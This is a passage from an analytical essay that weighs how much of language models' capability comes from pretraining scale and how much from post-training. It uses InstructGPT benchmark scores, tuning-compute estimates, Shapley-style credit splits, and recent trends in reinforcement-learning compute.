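Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may mean only that extra compute doesn't help on a particular test. This seems to have happened on the benchmarks behind the "more than 130" figure, which are TruthfulQA and two summarisation datasets. On summarisation, untuned GPT-3 scored 18.2 at 1.3B, 19.7 at 6B and 19.6 at 175B on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100. With scores that flat, a small improvement is enough to beat a model more than a hundred times larger, and the tuned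 1.3B model did so with 21.4. For each of the twelve models, Ouyang and colleagues also report scores on the two summarisation datasets that are identical to three decimals. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the two datasets count as one result at most.

On TruthfulQA, the automatic grader judged 31.2% of the *untuned* 1.3B model's answers true, whether or not they were informative, compared with 28.4% for the untuned 175B model. The lower-bound rule gives a CEG above 130 whenever a 1.3B model beats a 175B one, so here it gives that CEG without any tuning.

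Tuning lowered scores on some other benchmarks. On DROP without worked examples, the tuned 175B model did worse than the untuned 1.3B one. If we apply the same rule to losses, tuning hurt the large model's score more than a 130-fold cut in compute would have. Adding a few examples to the prompt recovered most of that loss, which is another reason not to read these ratios as amounts of ability.

The large GPT-3 was probably also easier to beat than a well-trained model of its size, because it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and later scaling laws recommend roughly 20. Davidson and colleagues found how much undertraining can matter when they estimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They got figures above 9 on several benchmarks with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was undertrained for its size. But when they used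 another developer's models, which they expected to be less undertrained, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks.

### What the tuning cost

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the one-time compute for tuning InstructGPT was about 0.31% of pretraining compute. They multiplied 13,000 demonstrations by 16 passes and an assumed 2,048 tokens each, which gives 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of GPT-3's 300 billion pretraining tokens. The 256,000 reinforcement learning episodes, with the same assumed length, add another 0.17%.

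OpenAI's own total is nearly six times higher, at 64.9 petaflop/s-days out of 3,640, or 1.8%. The two sources' figures for instruction tuning match at about 0.13% (4.9 petaflop/s-days in OpenAI's figures). The whole difference is in reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI's figure is 1.65%.

The missing compute probably went to pretraining data, since Ouyang and colleagues mixed eight pretraining examples into the RLHF run for every episode. Counting nine sequences per episode instead of one raises the estimate from 0.17% to about 1.6%, close to the actual figure. The match may be partly luck, because they also say the mix only doubled the training time. But if the sequences were similar in length, about eight-ninths of the text in the run was the kind of web text GPT-3 had already trained on. Even in 2022, the two stages were less separate than the argument for crediting scale requires.

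### Dividing credit between two causes

Suppose a small and a large model get these invented scores on some test:

| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 45 |
| Large model | 25 | 75 |

As with InstructGPT, the small tuned model scores higher than the large untuned one, and the large tuned model scores highest. Tuning adds 35 points to the small model and 50 to the large one. Scale adds 15 points without tuning and 30 with it. The large tuned model scores 65 points higher than the small untuned one.

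How those 65 points divide depends on which change comes first. If the developer scales first, scale gets 15 and tuning gets 50. If the developer tunes first, tuning gets 35 and scale gets 30. Averaging over both orders gives tuning 42.5 and scale 22.5. This average, known as the Shapley value, is a convention. Fifteen of the points appear only when both changes are present, and the average splits them equally between tuning and scale.

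Changing the starting point can reverse which factor gets more credit. Suppose an untrained network scores 0 with or without tuning. From that baseline, pretraining the large model adds 25 points without tuning and 75 with it, for an average of 50. Tuning adds 0 or 50, for an average of 25. Tuning's share of the credit falls from about two-thirds in the first calculation to one-third in this one, although the final model and its score of 75 are the same. Someone deciding whether to build a bigger model should start from the small one. Someone asking where the finished model's abilities came from will be tempted to start from the untrained one. Both questions are sensible, and much of the dispute over credit comes from confusing them.

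The same calculation can be done for real models using Ouyang and colleagues' scores. For HellaSwag and DROP, the table uses results from prompts without worked examples. For TruthfulQA, it uses the grader's combined score.

| Measure | 1.3B untuned | 1.3B tuned | 175B untuned | 175B tuned | Average credit to tuning | Average credit to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 68.9 | 26.5 | 23.1 |
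| HellaSwag (%) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 1.5 | 24.4 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 18.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| DROP (F1) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 | −7.6 | 5.2 |

Scale accounts for nearly all of the models' ability to pick plausible continuations on HellaSwag, about half of their performance on TruthfulQA and roughly a quarter on summaries. Tuning lowered performance on DROP. These results all come from the same six-year-old family of base models and the same tuning run, so any single figure for the share of capability that comes from scale will mostly reflect the choice of tests.

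### Latent potential and a fixed base model

Lambert's elicitation account gives scale a larger role than his comparison with a Formula 1 season might suggest. In his Interconnects essay, he argues that pretrained models have more latent potential than early, simple post-training could draw out, which would explain how developers made such quick progress on nearly unchanged base models. He also says that a bigger base model can absorb a wider range of changes, so scaling lets post-training progress faster. He describes pretraining as slow, with a largely hidden role in the gains users notice, but arguably still the most important part of training.

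He considers the success of reinforcement learning the best support for this account, because a few thousand mathematics prompts can achieve more than millions of supervised examples. The number of prompts understates the amount of training, since the model attempts each one many times and a checker marks every attempt. His definition of post-training also includes mid-training, which is treated as part of the base model in most experiments on base models. Some gains that he credits to post-training would therefore appear in those experiments as abilities the base model already had.

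Some evidence from industry supports Lambert's view that better base models still help. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, builds its Composer models by further training an open base model. Its *Composer 2 technical report* finds that lowering the pretraining loss improved performance after reinforcement learning. However, Cursor lowered the loss by training more on code, not by using a larger network.

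The most serious challenge comes from cases where capability rose without a change of base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so post-training and more reinforcement learning drove all the gains for 18 months. If that is right, bigger pretraining runs can't explain the progress between those models, which included the arrival of reasoning models.

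Toby Ord describes the wider shift in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-1 and GPT-4 came from scaling up pretraining by a factor of a million. OpenAI scaled it up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model, while developers turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on existing base models. Lambert had expected GPT-4.5 to be a more exciting base to build on.

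Trends across developers support the same conclusion. In a November 2026 comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares how quickly each developer's best models improved on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both jumps may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. Many people had instead attributed the second jump to coding agents speeding up AI research.

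Two jumps at different times are better evidence than one, because a change that affected the whole industry at once couldn't easily produce them. Still, the evidence covers only two developers, the data are noisy, and each developer changed many other things in the same period. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, also thinks the speed-up is likely due to models that reason at length after reinforcement learning. If so, part of the gain comes from the extra compute these models spend on each answer.

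None of this refutes Lambert. Every later gain may have required the fixed base model, and eighteen months of improvement could have come from drawing out what GPT-4o already had. The evidence does count against crediting those gains to pretraining *scale*, which didn't change. It counts less against scale in general, because OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning. Someone who thinks capability comes from compute, wherever a developer uses it, can accept the whole history. But that hypothesis is different from one about ever larger pretrained networks, and anyone who adopts it has to give up the claim that tuning adds little.

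### When post-training takes most of the compute

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that spending on the reinforcement learning stage was still "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. DeepSeek's R1, released the same month, is consistent with this. Its reinforcement learning used about 5% as many GPU hours as its pretraining.

Post-training's share of compute can now be far higher. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor spent more compute on post-training the model than went into pretraining it. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, the later stages used almost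 six times as much compute as that training did.

The share may be quite different at a developer of general models, because Composer is a specialised coding model and its maker didn't pay for the original pretraining. "Additional training" probably also includes more next-token training on code, as it did for Composer 2, in which case reinforcement learning alone accounts for less than 85%. Even so, costs seem to be rising beyond Cursor. Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining had become by early 2023.

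The share also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or arithmetic. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating text. At the middle of both ranges, an operation in reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as one in pretraining. R1's 5% of GPU hours would then be only about 2.6% of the arithmetic, and a reinforcement learning stage that did half of all the arithmetic would take two-thirds of the chip time. Since final training runs are a minority of what developers spend on research compute, a full accounting would also have to include the failed and exploratory runs behind each stage.

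Experiments suggest that giving post-training a high share of a compute budget can be the best use of it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fixes the total compute and tries different splits between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It finds that at small budgets nearly everything should go to pretraining, because starting reinforcement learning earlier doesn't make up for a weaker starting model. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings diminishing returns, and for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

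Better pretraining raises the share of the tuning budget that should go to reinforcement learning. This fits the joint-cause picture well, since each stage is more useful when the other has been done well. But the trend may not continue indefinitely. In the theoretical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls, as supervised tuning takes over more of the training.

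Some developers may stop separating the stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixes mid-training data into the reinforcement learning updates, as InstructGPT's developers did with web text on a smaller scale. On tests of generalisation, this beat running the stages in sequence at almost every compute budget. A model trained this way has no checkpoint that marks the end of the base model, so it would be unclear which model a claim about the base model's existing capabilities referred to.

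As post-training grows, the claim that it adds little compute becomes false, and the same claim about data is getting harder to maintain. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. This doesn't prove that the extra training taught new abilities, because a developer can use a lot of training to make existing ones reliable. But it weakens the old argument that post-training must contribute little because it uses little compute and data.

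The premise may still hold for information. A long search can end in a short result, as it did when Morris and colleagues used 90,000 attempted solutions to set 13 numbers. A defender of scale can therefore say that post-training, however much compute it uses, mostly finds a small amount of information that brings out what pretraining stored. But the defender has to judge both stages by the same standard. If post-training gets no credit for its compute because the result is short, pretraining can't get credit merely for using a lot of compute, yet the scaling hypothesis is a claim about compute. If compute does earn credit, most of the credit for what Composer 2.5 can do goes to the training that came after its base model. Cursor still seems to think base models matter, since it is now training a significantly larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.
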